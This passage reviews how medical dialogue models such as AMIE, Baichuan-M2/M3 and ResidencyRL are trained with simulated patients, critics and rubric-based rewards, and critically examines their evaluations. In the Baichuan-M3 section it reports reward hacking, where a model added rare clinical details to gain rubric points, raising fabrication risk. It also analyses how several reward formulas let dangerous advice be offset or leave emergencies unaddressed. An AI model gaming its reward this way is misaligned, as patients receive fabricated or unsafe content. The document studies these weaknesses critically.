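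AMIE did the grading, and it had also written the comments that the revised version followed. Tu and colleagues had checked its grades against those of specialists and found that it agreed with a specialist about as often as a second specialist did. That was a reasonable precaution, but the check paired consultations by AMIE with consultations by physicians, which differ conspicuously in length and style. Two versions of a dialogue that AMIE wrote differ much less, so the agreement does not establish that AMIE can judge between them.

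None of the four criteria measures whether the doctor took a complete history or reached the right diagnosis. The revised carpal tunnel dialogue would plausibly score higher on empathy than the original, even though the revision removed the drug names and the warning.

More importantly, the test compares training examples and does not measure the performance of the model trained on them. The version of AMIE tested in the OSCE used a strong base model, PaLM 2, along with the real transcripts and the simulated dialogues. For each reply, it also summarised the case and listed possible diagnoses, drafted a response, then checked and revised it. The preprint reports no OSCE results for a version trained without the simulated dialogues, or for one trained on dialogues produced without the critic. AMIE's lead over the physicians could therefore be due mainly to PaLM 2 and the extra reasoning, and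 the critic's contribution is unknown.

### Written principles for a critic

Tu and colleagues say that the critic could improve the dialogues only as far as they could explain to it what makes a dialogue good. In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024) tested how much that explanation matters. They used AMIE's set-up of patient, doctor, moderator and critic, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four roles, and varied only the critic's written principles, or constitution. One critic had a detailed guide to communication with patients, another had a shorter text on empathy, a third was told only that it was commenting on a doctor, and the fourth had no principles.

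Each critic commented once on a consultation, and the doctor then repeated the consultation. The 215 raters, recruited online, compared the resulting conversations in pairs. They preferred the conversations based on the detailed guide when judging how well the doctor built a relationship, involved the patient in decisions and responded to emotions. No constitution was clearly better than another for gathering or providing information. The detailed guide did worse than no principles on whether the patient understood what to do to look after her health.

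Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate emotional warmth by adding sensitive-sounding phrases, whereas managing an exchange of information takes planning and an idea of what the other person knows. This fits the carpal tunnel example, where the doctor copied the reassuring sentence exactly but left out the medicines. Many of their raters also disliked wordy or overly emotional replies, even when they rated those replies as more empathetic.

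The experiment is too small to settle the matter. It used two patients, with one conversation for each patient and constitution, for a total of eight. The 215 raters give a precise idea of what people thought of those eight conversations, but another run with the same prompts might have gone differently. Raters judged information gathering by whether the patient had the chance to ask everything she wanted, not by whether the doctor found out what was wrong. The critic without principles still gave feedback, so the comparison cannot show whether criticism helps at all. The doctor was also instructed not to tell the patient to see a healthcare provider, and no constitution for the critic was likely to overcome that instruction.

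### Reinforcement learning in the multi-visit AMIE

Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, extended AMIE to patients who come back with test results and side effects. Nature published the paper in 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. The new AMIE uses a different base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and adds a second component that reads clinical guidelines and writes a management plan during the conversation.

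The team found that its earlier simulated dialogues often lacked recommendations for the patient and that the real ones were still noisy, so it used the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite both. It instructed the model to keep the clinical content, make the doctor much more empathetic, state the next steps at the end and remove physical examinations, which are impossible in a chat. In some cases the patient could mention the finding instead. This makes the dialogue smooth, but a real patient at home may be unable to report what a doctor found by examining them.

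For the new three-visit dialogues, Gemini 1.5 Pro first outlined each visit, including what the doctor would learn and which diagnoses would remain. It then drafted the whole conversation in one go. The simulated doctor in the first AMIE started without the answers, but Gemini already had them when it wrote the doctor's questions. HuatuoGPT's conversations had the same weakness.

Filtering was stricter than before. Gemini 1.5 Pro checked every dialogue for unsafe or unsupported statements, premature diagnoses, invented facts and poor formatting, and dialogues that failed any check were discarded. These checks address safety far more directly than the first critic's instructions did. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the dialogues, so it could miss its own errors.

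After supervised fine-tuning, Palepu and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,483 preferences:

| What the pair contained | Pairs | How the preferred one was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a patient in a single visit | 470 | Clinical experts |
| Cardiology plans, by AMIE and an expert | 1,473 | The expert's plan, by default |
| Breast cancer plans, by AMIE and an expert | 100 | The expert's plan, by default |
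| Replies to a patient in a single visit | 2,184 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Explanations of an exam answer | 191 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Summaries of patient records | 65 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

The team counts the cardiology and breast cancer pairs as human feedback, but they rest on the same assumption as PrivMedChat's pairs, that the doctor's answer is always better. For cardiology, the team sensibly rewrote AMIE's plans in the experts' shorter style, which makes it harder for the reward model to identify the preferred answer by length. Without these pairs, the human feedback consists of 470 comparisons in which people judged which of two replies was better. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied 82% of the preferences about what to say to a patient.

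While designing the planning component, Palepu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the component's plans with reference plans written by people. On average, Gemini favoured the generated plans between 75% and 95% of the time, depending on the design. The researchers attributed this to the tendency of judge models to prefer machine-written text, and used the scores only to rank designs. A reward model trained on Gemini's preferences between replies could learn a similar bias, and there would be no human-written plan for comparison to reveal it.

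In the reinforcement learning stage, AMIE wrote the next reply in 13,104 unfinished single-visit dialogues, and the reward model scored it. Another 191 prompts asked for explanations of exam answers. No patient answered AMIE's replies, so the reward for a question depended on how good it seemed at that point in the dialogue, regardless of whether it would have uncovered anything.

An OSCE compared the finished system with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases of three visits each. Actors again played the patients over text chat, and specialists graded the consultations. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same 627 guideline documents. At the first visit, specialists rated 88% of AMIE's plans and 74% of the physicians' as appropriate overall. At the follow-up visits the difference was no longer significant. AMIE's treatments agreed with the guidelines more often at all three visits,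 by 12 to 15 percentage points, and its instructions were more precise. It ordered unnecessary tests slightly more often at follow-up, but the difference was well within chance. The paper reports 100% against 98% for follow-up advice as significant at p < 0.001, which looks like a misprint because a difference of two cases in 100 cannot produce that p-value.

AMIE and the physicians still made many errors on questions about medicines, even with the right document available. In a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder ones correctly with access to the drug reference, and the physicians 47.8%. The team had selected questions that Gemini could not answer from memory, so the error rates were higher than they would be in ordinary prescribing.

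Palepu and colleagues say the exam was easier than practice in several respects. The cases had definite answers, patients at follow-up visits reported only changes related to their main complaint, and the visits were only a day or two apart, which made it easier for the physicians to remember earlier ones. Palepu and colleagues also say that AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

The exam tested all the changes at once, so its results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The reinforcement learning stage used only single-visit conversations and gave no direct practice in following a patient over time. AMIE's performance at the follow-up visits more likely came from the three-visit dialogues, the guidelines and the planning component.

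## Reinforcement learning with simulated patients in Baichuan-M2 and Baichuan-M3

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, uses simulated patients in reinforcement learning for its medical models. The models question a simulated patient, get an answer to whatever they ask, and receive a reward based on their performance. In AMIE's reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward model scored the agent's next reply, and no patient responded to it.

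In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to continue conversations that someone else conducted, so its training data contains few of the situations that its own mistakes create. If it doesn't ask about medicines early on, for example, it will have had few examples of a doctor noticing the omission ten turns later and going back. Training a model on its own consultations produces such situations often, but it requires a patient who can answer any question and a grader that can assess new conversations. Baichuan trained models to play the patient and to grade the consultations.

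### Patients from medical records and rubrics from a model

*Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 32 billion parameters. One of its main contributors, Chengfeng Dou, also led the study of six consultation rules. Each simulated patient's complaint and history come from anonymised medical records, to which the developers added a personality type and a social background. For example, an extroverted patient asks about treatments unprompted, and a patient who is short of money resists expensive options.

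Reinforcement learning needs so many conversations that the patient simulator had to be small. But small models revealed facts before the doctor asked, contradicted the record, and ended conversations too early or not at all. The team therefore split the job among three components. One determines whether the conversation is over, one writes the patient's reply in character, and one checks the reply against the record.

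To produce the rubrics, medical experts first set out what a good response should cover, and a model proposed criteria. Clinicians chose the criteria that suited each case and weighted each one from −10 to 10, with negative weights for undesirable behaviour. The team used language models to expand this collection, then trained a rubric generator on it, which can write criteria for any new conversation during training. A judge model then decides whether the response meets each criterion.

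The paper on the next model, *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives the formula for turning these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (sum of the weights met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

Suppose the rubric for the woman with swollen lips gives 8 points for asking which pill she takes, 4 for asking about her breathing and −8 for telling her to keep taking the pill. A reply that asks both questions but tells her to keep taking the pill earns (12 − 8 + 8) / 20 = 0.6. A reply that asks only about her breathing and doesn't tell her to keep taking the pill earns the same. Good questions can therefore make up for dangerous advice unless the weights are chosen carefully.

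The team checked the generator's rubrics against those that experts selected for 100 cases, and reports 92.7% consistency. GPT-4.1 judged consistency, counting two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same aspect of a response. This test is lenient, because two criteria about medication safety could match even if only one mentions the relevant drug. The experts also selected from criteria that a model had proposed, so the comparison would not reveal a danger that the model failed to list.

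### Three stages, ending with fragments of dialogue

Baichuan-M2's reinforcement learning began with problems that have a single correct answer, in mathematics, programming and medicine. In the second stage, the model answered open-ended medical questions, and the judge graded its answers against the generated rubrics. The judge often misapplied negative criteria, which describe undesirable behaviours, by grading whether the answer was good instead of whether it matched the description. Separate instructions for positive and negative criteria made the grading more reliable.

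Answers also grew longer as the model learned to cover every criterion, so the team added a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens. Shortening an answer from 1,600 tokens to 400 raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2. The bonus applies only when the group of attempts is scoring well, which stops the model from earning it with short, poor answers.

The team made two changes to GRPO that affect what the model learns. It dropped the KL penalty, which would have limited the growth of the reward, and it stopped dividing each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, ordinary GRPO gives the best one an advantage of 1.41, the same as if they had scored 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10. In Baichuan's version, the best attempt's advantage is 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, so trivial differences between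 attempts have little effect.

The third stage added the simulated patient. After each exchange, the program cut out a piece of the conversation and the rubric generator wrote criteria for it. The model then wrote the next reply, and the judge scored that reply alone. The team says it used fragments because the simulator sometimes repeated itself, talked for too long or began to act as the doctor, and these faults accumulate over a long conversation. Short fragments contain fewer of them and provide feedback at every turn. The team discarded incoherent fragments and said it planned to move to complete consultations.

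Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 and GPT-5 scored 46.2 on the hardest 1,000 conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which a judge model applies criteria written by doctors. In HealthBench, a model writes one reply to a given conversation, which is also what the fragments trained Baichuan-M2 to do. In the team's other test, medical experts compared Baichuan-M2's answers on 57 complex hospital cases with those of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations. They preferred its safety in only 34%, though this was slightly more often than they preferred gpt-oss-120B's. Each case was a file of about 3,000 Chinese characters, so neither model had to question anyone.

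### Baichuan-M3: a reward for each stage of the consultation

For Baichuan-M3, the team gave the simulated patients less personality, because patients who took the initiative had disrupted consultations and made them hard to reproduce. In three quarters of the new training sessions, the patient only answers questions. In the rest, the doctor model continues a prepared conversation that ends with the patient asking an anxious question, such as how serious the illness is. The team withholds the prepared conversation from the patient simulator, which might copy its style, so the simulator has no record of the worry that the doctor model is addressing.

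Training divides a consultation into four stages, each with its own reward:

1. The model questions the patient.
2. It lists the possible diagnoses.
3. It chooses laboratory tests and scans.
4. It gives a final diagnosis.

Each stage starts from everything the model wrote in earlier stages. Between stages, the program discards consultations that score below a quality threshold, so that the model is not trained to diagnose from a poor patient history.

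For the questioning stage, a rubric grades the inquiry as a whole, and a second check looks for faults in each exchange, such as repetition or a safety risk. A fault multiplies the reward for that exchange by a number below 1. The program compares the result with the group's average before any such penalties:

advantage of an exchange = (penalty factor × score of the inquiry − group mean) / group standard deviation

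If an inquiry scores 0.7 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a faultless exchange in it gets an advantage of 1. A repeated question, with a factor of about 0.1, gets −5.3, so training strongly discourages it even though the inquiry went well. Stiff phrasing, with a factor of about 0.9, still gets 0.3. Plain GRPO would give all three exchanges the same advantage.

In the team's comparison, which used GPT-5 to judge repetition and logic, plain GRPO improved rubric scores but made the doctor model repeat itself more. A penalty on the whole consultation reduced the repetition but made the questioning disjointed. Penalties on single exchanges reduced it without that side effect, but they apply only to what the doctor model says. If it never asks about a red flag, the omission has to be penalized through the rubric for the whole inquiry.

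### Checking factual claims

*Baichuan-M3* also reports that the rubric training used for M2 was prone to reward hacking, and that the model had added rare clinical details to gain marginal points, which increased the risk of fabrication. The team responded by checking individual claims. A small model splits an answer into factual statements, and a second model searches medical sources and labels each statement as supported, refuted or uncertain.

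Searching for thousands of statements at every training step would be too slow, so the program reuses earlier results for statements with the same meaning. The team admits that this can treat statements with slightly different doses as equivalent. The remedy it suggests also groups statements by similarity of meaning, so it seems unlikely to tell two doses apart. The small model also found only 73% of the statements that GPT-5 extracted from the same answers, and training could not penalise errors in the statements it missed.

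A model can evade a simple penalty on its share of false statements by adding true but useless remarks or by saying very little. The team therefore merges statements that repeat each other, gives central ones more weight, and phases in the penalty as the answer's rubric score rises. An answer scoring below 0.75 loses almost nothing for false claims, one at 0.85 receives half the penalty, and one at 0.95 receives nearly all of it. This is meant to let the model learn to reason before it has to avoid false claims.

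With this reward, a model that cannot reduce its errors can score higher by giving a less complete answer. For example, if a fifth of an answer's claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain, the total reward is about 0.78 for a rubric score of 0.80 but only 0.75 for a rubric score of 0.95. At the error rates the team reports, the answer with the higher rubric score still gets the higher total reward.

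| Model | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without fact training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Fact training roughly halved the refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. The improvement is substantial, although the test used a more thorough version of the checker that had supplied the reward. The team also reports the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared, 3.5%, counting each uncertain claim as half a refuted one. GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer refuted claims, and Baichuan-M3 leads only because it made fewer uncertain ones.

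The rates are per claim, and the extractor found about 47 claims in an answer. A rate of 2.45% therefore means roughly one refuted claim per answer, down from two before fact training. Most of these claims may be harmless, but a wrong dose and a wrong date count equally in the rate.

The team also examined whether the model's false claims matched its answers when asked separately. It concludes that the remaining errors are mostly "honest", meaning that the model makes the same mistake in both settings. Yet only 44.9% of the refuted claims fully matched the separate answers.

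### Merging separately trained models

Training one model on several kinds of reward at once can make it better at one task and worse at another. Baichuan's developers therefore trained separate teacher models, including ones for questioning patients, giving health advice and general reasoning, and then combined them into a single student model.

The student first imitates recorded answers from all the teachers. Training raises the probability of a teacher's token only when the student gives it a lower probability than the teacher did. In a test that added the advice teacher's skills to the questioning model, this rule gave a HealthBench score of 61.1, against 58.6 for ordinary imitation, and the model's questioning performance hardly changed. The student then practises on its own, with task rewards and a penalty for diverging from the teachers. The form of this penalty favours following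 one teacher's approach over averaging conflicting ones.

### How Baichuan-M3 compared with doctors

The team built an OSCE-style test, ScanBench, with 303 cases from 12 departments. The patient is apparently a model, although the paper calls it a "standardized patient". GPT-4.1 checks how many checklist items the doctor covered while questioning the patient. Fixed answer lists determine the scores for choosing tests and for the final diagnosis.

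Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 12.4 points more than GPT-5.2 and over 20 more than experienced hospital doctors. On the part that covers red flags and urgent risks, it scored 75.8 and the doctors scored 40.1. The scoring favours whoever asks the most questions, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors missed most of the warning signs. The checklists average 29 items per case, and a doctor who recognises the problem after ten questions and stops will miss many of them. Baichuan-M3 was also trained against rubrics for this kind of inquiry. A count of the dangerous cases that the model and the doctors each sent home would be better evidence about safety.

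The team acknowledges that the model still makes rare high-risk errors, seldom links its statements to explicit evidence, and handles single text consultations without following patients over time.

### What smaller systems reward

Academic groups have tried other rewards on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *DoctorAgent-RL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each consultation with a single total. The agent earns up to 10 points for word overlap with the recorded diagnosis and recommendation. It also gains 1 point for each question the patient answers and loses 2 for each one the patient refuses as repeated or irrelevant. Word overlap is hard to exploit but medically crude. If the recorded diagnosis is "type 2 diabetes", an answer of "type 1 diabetes" would earn two thirds of the points for the diagnosis because two of its three words match.

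Training raised the average score for diagnosis and advice from 42.6 to 53.9 out of 100, while supervised fine-tuning alone reached 47.4. A judge model graded each answer from 0 to 5 and the team multiplied the grades by 20, so 53.9 corresponds to an average grade of about 2.7. A grade of 3 means the answer only partly matches the recorded one in meaning. The test patients were simulated, and their case descriptions included symptoms that a model had added to fit the diagnosis, which makes the cases easier than the original conversations.

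*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to score every turn on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. A turn that fails on safety gets −1 regardless of its other scores, and one that fails on reasoning or accuracy gets −0.75. This prevents a high empathy score from offsetting dangerous advice, which could happen under a plain weighted sum. A correct final diagnosis earns a further reward. The agent also stores its high-scoring turns, and the program shows it the best of them as suggestions when a similar situation arises.

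Doctor-R1 scored 36.29 on HealthBench, compared with 25.13 for its base model and 31.69 for a version without stored experience. Five people without medical training compared finished conversations, and two physicians rated the agent's clinical skills, but nobody played the patient. The physicians found the retrieved suggestions helpful in 83.87% of cases, which is consistent with 26 out of 31, and harmful in none.

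The comparison with Baichuan-M2 is less reliable. Lai and colleagues give Baichuan-M2 a score of 33.16 on HealthBench, while Baichuan reports 60.1. HealthBench divides its conversations into seven themes, and Baichuan-M2 scores below 29 on all seven in their table. Those scores cannot average 33.16, so at least some of the figures must be wrong. The claim that Doctor-R1 leads Baichuan-M2 by 25 points in communication relies on one of these figures.

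*ATPO* searches over branches of the dialogue. From the same point in a consultation, the agent can try different questions and compare where they lead, which gives a fairer idea of what each question contributed. But the number of branches grows quickly, and three possible questions at each of five turns already make 243 conversations.

### The value of a question

*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a question for the information it produces. It breaks each case into separate facts and scores a set of facts by the log probability the model assigns to the right answer when given those facts.

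Take the woman with swollen lips again, and suppose that there are two possible diagnoses, an allergy at 80% and a reaction to her blood pressure pill at 20%. The second is correct. The doctor asks for the name of the pill, and she says lisinopril. Assume that every patient with this drug reaction takes such a pill, but only 5% of patients with an allergy do. The probability of a drug reaction is now

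0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 83%

The answer is worth log(0.83 / 0.20) = 1.43.

The value of learning the pill's name also depends on what the doctor already knows. Suppose the patient has no itching, which is three times as likely with the drug reaction as with an allergy. If the doctor learns this first, the probability of the drug reaction rises from 20% to 43%. The name of the pill then raises it to 94%, a gain of only 0.78. ProMed uses the Shapley value, which averages a fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could come out. On average, the name of the pill is worth 1.10 and the lack of itching 0.44. ProMed then converts these values into shares that add up to 1, so a question that reveals the pill earns 0.66 and one about itching earns 0.34.

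Because the final step never produces a share of zero, asking about an irrelevant fact would still earn 0.18 if the case file also contained one. More seriously, the measure undervalues ruling out rare dangers. If a doctor is already 90% sure that a patient has a strained chest muscle, a question that rules out a heart attack might raise that figure to 99%. The question's value would be only 0.10, about a fifteenth of the value of the pill's name. A careful doctor would still ask it because a wrong diagnosis could do serious harm, but the formula uses only probabilities.

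Ding and colleagues report a gain of 54.45% over models that answer without asking questions, and 6.29% over earlier methods. The tests used benchmark cases with some facts withheld and did not require human patients.

### Rewarding parts of a consultation

There is a good case for rewarding each turn as well as the final diagnosis. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only the diagnosis, accuracy on a test of multi-turn consultations fell from 60% to 52%, close to the base model's 49%. A single reward at the end evidently gave the agent too little guidance about its questions.

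But a series of sensible replies can still leave out the key question. Baichuan-M2's fragments have this weakness unless a generated rubric happens to require the missing question. They also don't directly reward deciding when to stop, or asking an early question whose importance becomes clear only later.

Baichuan-M3 largely corrects this by grading the complete inquiry, but its stages create other gaps. Because the program discards poor histories, the model gets little practice in making a diagnosis from one or in saying that it can't, even though real patients will sometimes leave it with a poor history. The order of the stages is also fixed, whereas a doctor who gets a surprising test result goes back and asks more questions, and a patient whose swollen lips are making it hard to breathe needs an ambulance before the doctor finishes taking a history.

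The four stages end with the diagnosis. A separate teacher model learned to give health advice from different prompts, and the team then merged both skills into the student. No reward described in the paper covers a whole consultation, from the first question to the final advice. The model could therefore learn to ask about a patient's medicines and to recommend painkillers without losing points for recommending a painkiller that interacts badly with a medicine the patient had mentioned.

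## Training on complete simulated consultations in ResidencyRL

ResidencyRL, which Google researchers released in August 2026, gives a single reward for the whole consultation, whereas Baichuan-M3 gave a separate reward for each stage. Liévin and colleagues started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and trained it with GRPO on simulated encounters of up to 60 messages and 8 tool calls. The tool calls are mostly entries in a medical record. The agent uses them to submit its diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, the urgency of the case, a management plan and a clinical note. A judge model grades these submissions and the conversation.

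### Generating 57,000 patients

The training set contains three kinds of cases:

| Kind of case | Cases | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary telehealth consultations | 49,870 | 83% |
| Cases with a hidden fact | 5,000 | 15% |
| Adversarial safety cases | 2,583 | 2% |

For an ordinary case, a program samples the patient's age from the age distribution of American telehealth users, then chooses a home town, a personality and how much effort the patient puts into answering, from one-word replies to full accounts. It picks the complaint from a list of 81, all equally likely, so nail fungus comes up as often as shortness of breath. Chest pain is not on the list, although some of the adversarial cases are heart attacks.

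Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, then writes the case file at one of five levels of complexity. At the highest level, a rare condition looks like a harmless one and the patient gives an unreliable history. The symptoms come from DDXPlus, an existing dataset that links findings to diseases, so the cases don't rely only on Gemini's own knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checks each file, although the paper describes the checking model as independent.

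To remove near-duplicates, the program compares the three-character strings in the patient summaries and discards cases with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This catches copies with a changed name or age, but it could miss the same case written in different words. The team used a stricter limit of 0.45 to keep test cases apart from training cases.

Each file with a hidden fact lists the question that reveals it and the diagnoses a doctor would consider with and without it. The fact may be the name of a drug, a habit, a trip abroad or a detail of a symptom. For example, a patient's story may suggest migraine except that the headache began like a thunderclap, which suggests bleeding around the brain.

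In adversarial cases, the patient makes safe care difficult. The nine categories include disguised emergencies, abuse, mental health crises and attempts to obtain unsafe prescriptions. A patient with a disguised emergency plays down the symptoms, blames something harmless and resists going to hospital. The patient gives in after one direct question at the mildest level and keeps up the deception for several turns at the hardest. The first AMIE's patients always answered honestly, so these cases fill a gap, but they make up only 2% of the mix.

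### What the patient with swollen lips teaches

Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patients. When playing the woman with swollen lips, it must not name her blood pressure drug until the doctor asks what it is. All the simulated patients should answer only the first question when the doctor asks several at once.

In the published encounter, the trained agent first asks about the patient's breathing, throat and tongue. It later asks whether she takes blood pressure medication, then asks for its exact name. From her answer, the agent correctly diagnoses swelling caused by lisinopril and classifies the case as an emergency. Its plan is to stop the drug, send her to an emergency department where staff can watch her airway, and avoid related drugs.

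The patient's history looks more complete than it is, because the agent often asks two questions in one message and the patient usually answers only one. For example, when the agent asks about allergies and about unexplained swelling in her family, she mentions only her penicillin allergy. The agent never asks about her family again, but it still lists hereditary swelling as a possibility.

The agent also never tells her to stop taking the pill or to go to hospital. It says only that a provider will be with her shortly, although her lips have been getting worse since the night before. The reward encourages this by deducting 2 points if the agent reveals the clinician's plan to the patient during the conversation. The penalty makes sense in a service where a clinician reads the plan within minutes. Otherwise, a patient in an emergency would leave the chat with no advice.

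### Six scores minus penalties

After each encounter, Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the agent's work in separate calls, one for each group of criteria. Every call has the case file, but only the documents relevant to its topic, so a warm tone is less likely to influence the score for a drug dose. Most items receive a score from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

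In every case, the agent loses 3 points for a contraindicated action, 2 for inventing clinical information and 1 for other safety problems. In adversarial cases, it also loses 3 each for missing a red flag, under-triage and an action the case file forbids, and 2 for omitting a critical question, such as asking a depressed patient about suicide. Technical faults and long conversations carry smaller penalties.

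Suppose that the agent questions the woman with swollen lips well and identifies lisinopril as the cause, but replaces it with enalapril. This drug belongs to the same class and can cause the same swelling. The scores might be:

| Dimension | Maximum points | Score from 1 to 5 | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.67 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Management | 1.00 | 4 | 0.75 |
| History-taking | 0.33 | 4 | 0.25 |
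| Communication | 0.33 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Documentation | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Style | 0.33 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.00 | | 2.50 |

The enalapril prescription carries a 3-point penalty, which brings the reward to −0.50. A consistent judge would also lower the management score, reducing the reward further. A useless consultation with the lowest score on everything but no penalty would earn 0, more than a skilled one with a dangerous prescription. Under Baichuan-M2's formula, by contrast, good questions could offset dangerous advice.

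If the agent never learns the name of the pill, its scores for diagnosis and management might both be 2 instead of 5. That lowers the reward by 1.25 points even without a penalty, so GRPO reinforces the attempts in which the agent asked for the name.

Capping the total penalty at 3 points is a weakness. Once the agent has incurred the full penalty for prescribing enalapril, inventing a test result adds no further penalty. If every attempt at a case contains a 3-point error, GRPO reinforces the attempt with the best scores, even if it contains three such errors and the others contain only one.

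The penalty for length starts at 0.1 for 30 turns and rises to 1.0 at 40. Without it, the agent asked about exhaustive lists of symptoms. Below 30 turns, an extra question carries no penalty and may raise the history-taking score, so the median encounter grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training. By contrast, Murphy and Saenz's agent was penalized for every question and learned to ask fewer.

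### Results on cases from the same generator

Liévin and colleagues first compared the trained agent with its base model on 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases, using the training judge as the grader. History-taking improved most. For questions about patients' social circumstances and habits, the score in ordinary cases rose from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5. That score is still poor, since a 3 means the agent covered the basics but missed relevant factors.

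The team also put five complete encounters into the base model's prompt to test whether good examples could replace training. High-scoring examples from the training process raised the model's management score from 0.825 to 0.843 out of 1, while the base model's own best encounters lowered it to 0.793. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.825 to 0.927.

Safety improved on some measures in the adversarial cases. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

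| Error in 200 adversarial cases | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical question | 65.5% (59.0–72.0) | 43.5% (37.0–50.0) |
| Missed red flag | 45.5% (39.0–52.5) | 31.5% (25.5–38.0) |
| Contraindicated action | 21.5% (16.0–27.5) | 16.5% (11.5–21.5) |
| Under-triage | 4.0% (1.5–7.0) | 4.5% (2.0–7.5) |

Missed questions and missed red flags both fell by too much to attribute to chance. Contraindicated actions fell from 43 cases to 33, but the intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether training reduced them. Under-triage rose from eight cases to nine. The paper gives no error rates for the 200 ordinary cases.

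The paper's abstract reports that missed red flags fell by 31%. This is a relative reduction, and the trained agent still missed a red flag in 63 of the 200 cases. Black Dot Research's *Does a new AI study mean doctors are being made obsolete?* (2026) examined a post on X that cited this and other results as proof that doctors were obsolete. It rated the claim false because every test took place in simulation.

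The agent under-triaged at most nine of the 63 patients in whom it missed a red flag. It seems to have been cautious enough to compensate for gaps in its questioning, at least when the danger was a medical emergency. In other adversarial cases, such as those about abuse, the right urgency rating may be of little help if the agent never discovers the problem.

### Why urgency scores rose but under-triage did not fall

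In the same adversarial cases, the number of encounters that scored at least 4 for urgency rose from 180 to 193. The urgency score penalizes under-triage, but also sending someone to an emergency department unnecessarily and being vague about where and when the patient should get care. Training could correct the other faults without helping the few patients whose urgency the agent underestimated.

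The judge was also inconsistent about urgency. After training, it scored only seven encounters below 4 for urgency, but in a separate call it counted nine as under-triaged. At least two of the under-triaged encounters therefore had good urgency scores.

The reward also did little to train the agent to avoid under-triage. If 2% of training encounters were adversarial and the base model under-triaged 4% of them, the under-triage penalty would have applied in about one encounter in 1,250 at the start of training, compared with about one in 110 for the penalty for missing a red flag. In ordinary cases there is no penalty for under-triage, and the urgency score is worth only 0.2 of the 3 points. Even if the scores for the plan's safety and overall quality also fell from 5 to 1, the agent would lose 0.7 points.

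The cap on penalties weakens the incentive further, because an agent that has missed a red flag has already lost 3 points and loses nothing more for under-triage. The paper tests none of these explanations. With eight or nine cases in each group, chance could also hide a real change in either direction.

The average reward can rise even if more patients are under-triaged. In the adversarial cases, higher scores for overall management quality alone add about 0.04 points to the average, while one more under-triaged patient in 200 lowers it by at most 0.015.

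### Benchmarks and oncology cases from outside the training set

Liévin and colleagues treat tests on other cases as their main evidence. On the AMIE Mx benchmark, which has 120 cases of three visits each, the trained agent improved on five of six groups of criteria. Management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, and communication from 83.7% to 92.2%. The abstract says the agent did better on all six, but the change in the sixth group, diagnosis and management, was well within chance (90.4% to 90.7%). The test uses new cases and a different rubric, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is again the judge.

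AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two benchmarks from other research projects, measure whether the agent reaches the right diagnosis with a simulated patient. The training used none of their cases or patient simulators.

| Test | Cases | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam-style cases | 215 | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 200 | 53.5% | 60.0% |
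| CRAFT-MD, diagnosis after questioning the patient | 1,273 | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| CRAFT-MD, diagnosis from the complete case description | 1,273 | 81.3% | 84.5% |

The paper treats all four gains as statistically insignificant. This is right for AgentClinic, where differences of this size could easily arise by chance. It may be too cautious for CRAFT-MD, where the confidence intervals overlap only slightly and a direct test might well have found a significant difference.

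CRAFT-MD also helps to separate skill in questioning from skill in diagnosis, because it tests the agent on the same cases with and without questioning. The base model's diagnostic accuracy was 23.2 percentage points lower when it had to question the patient than when it read the complete description. For the trained agent, the difference was 21.7 points. Most of the 4.7-point gain in accuracy after questioning therefore also appears when the agent reads the complete description. Training made the agent's questioning much more thorough by its own rubric, but did little to narrow the accuracy gap between the two formats.

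Oncologists wrote 300 cancer cases from scratch to test the trained agent in a specialty that its training did not cover. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the work of the trained agent and the base model with specialists' management plans. The trained agent scored higher overall in 42.9% of cases and the base model in 18.6%, and they tied in the rest. On safety and triage, the trained agent scored higher in 11.1% of cases and the base model in 6.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

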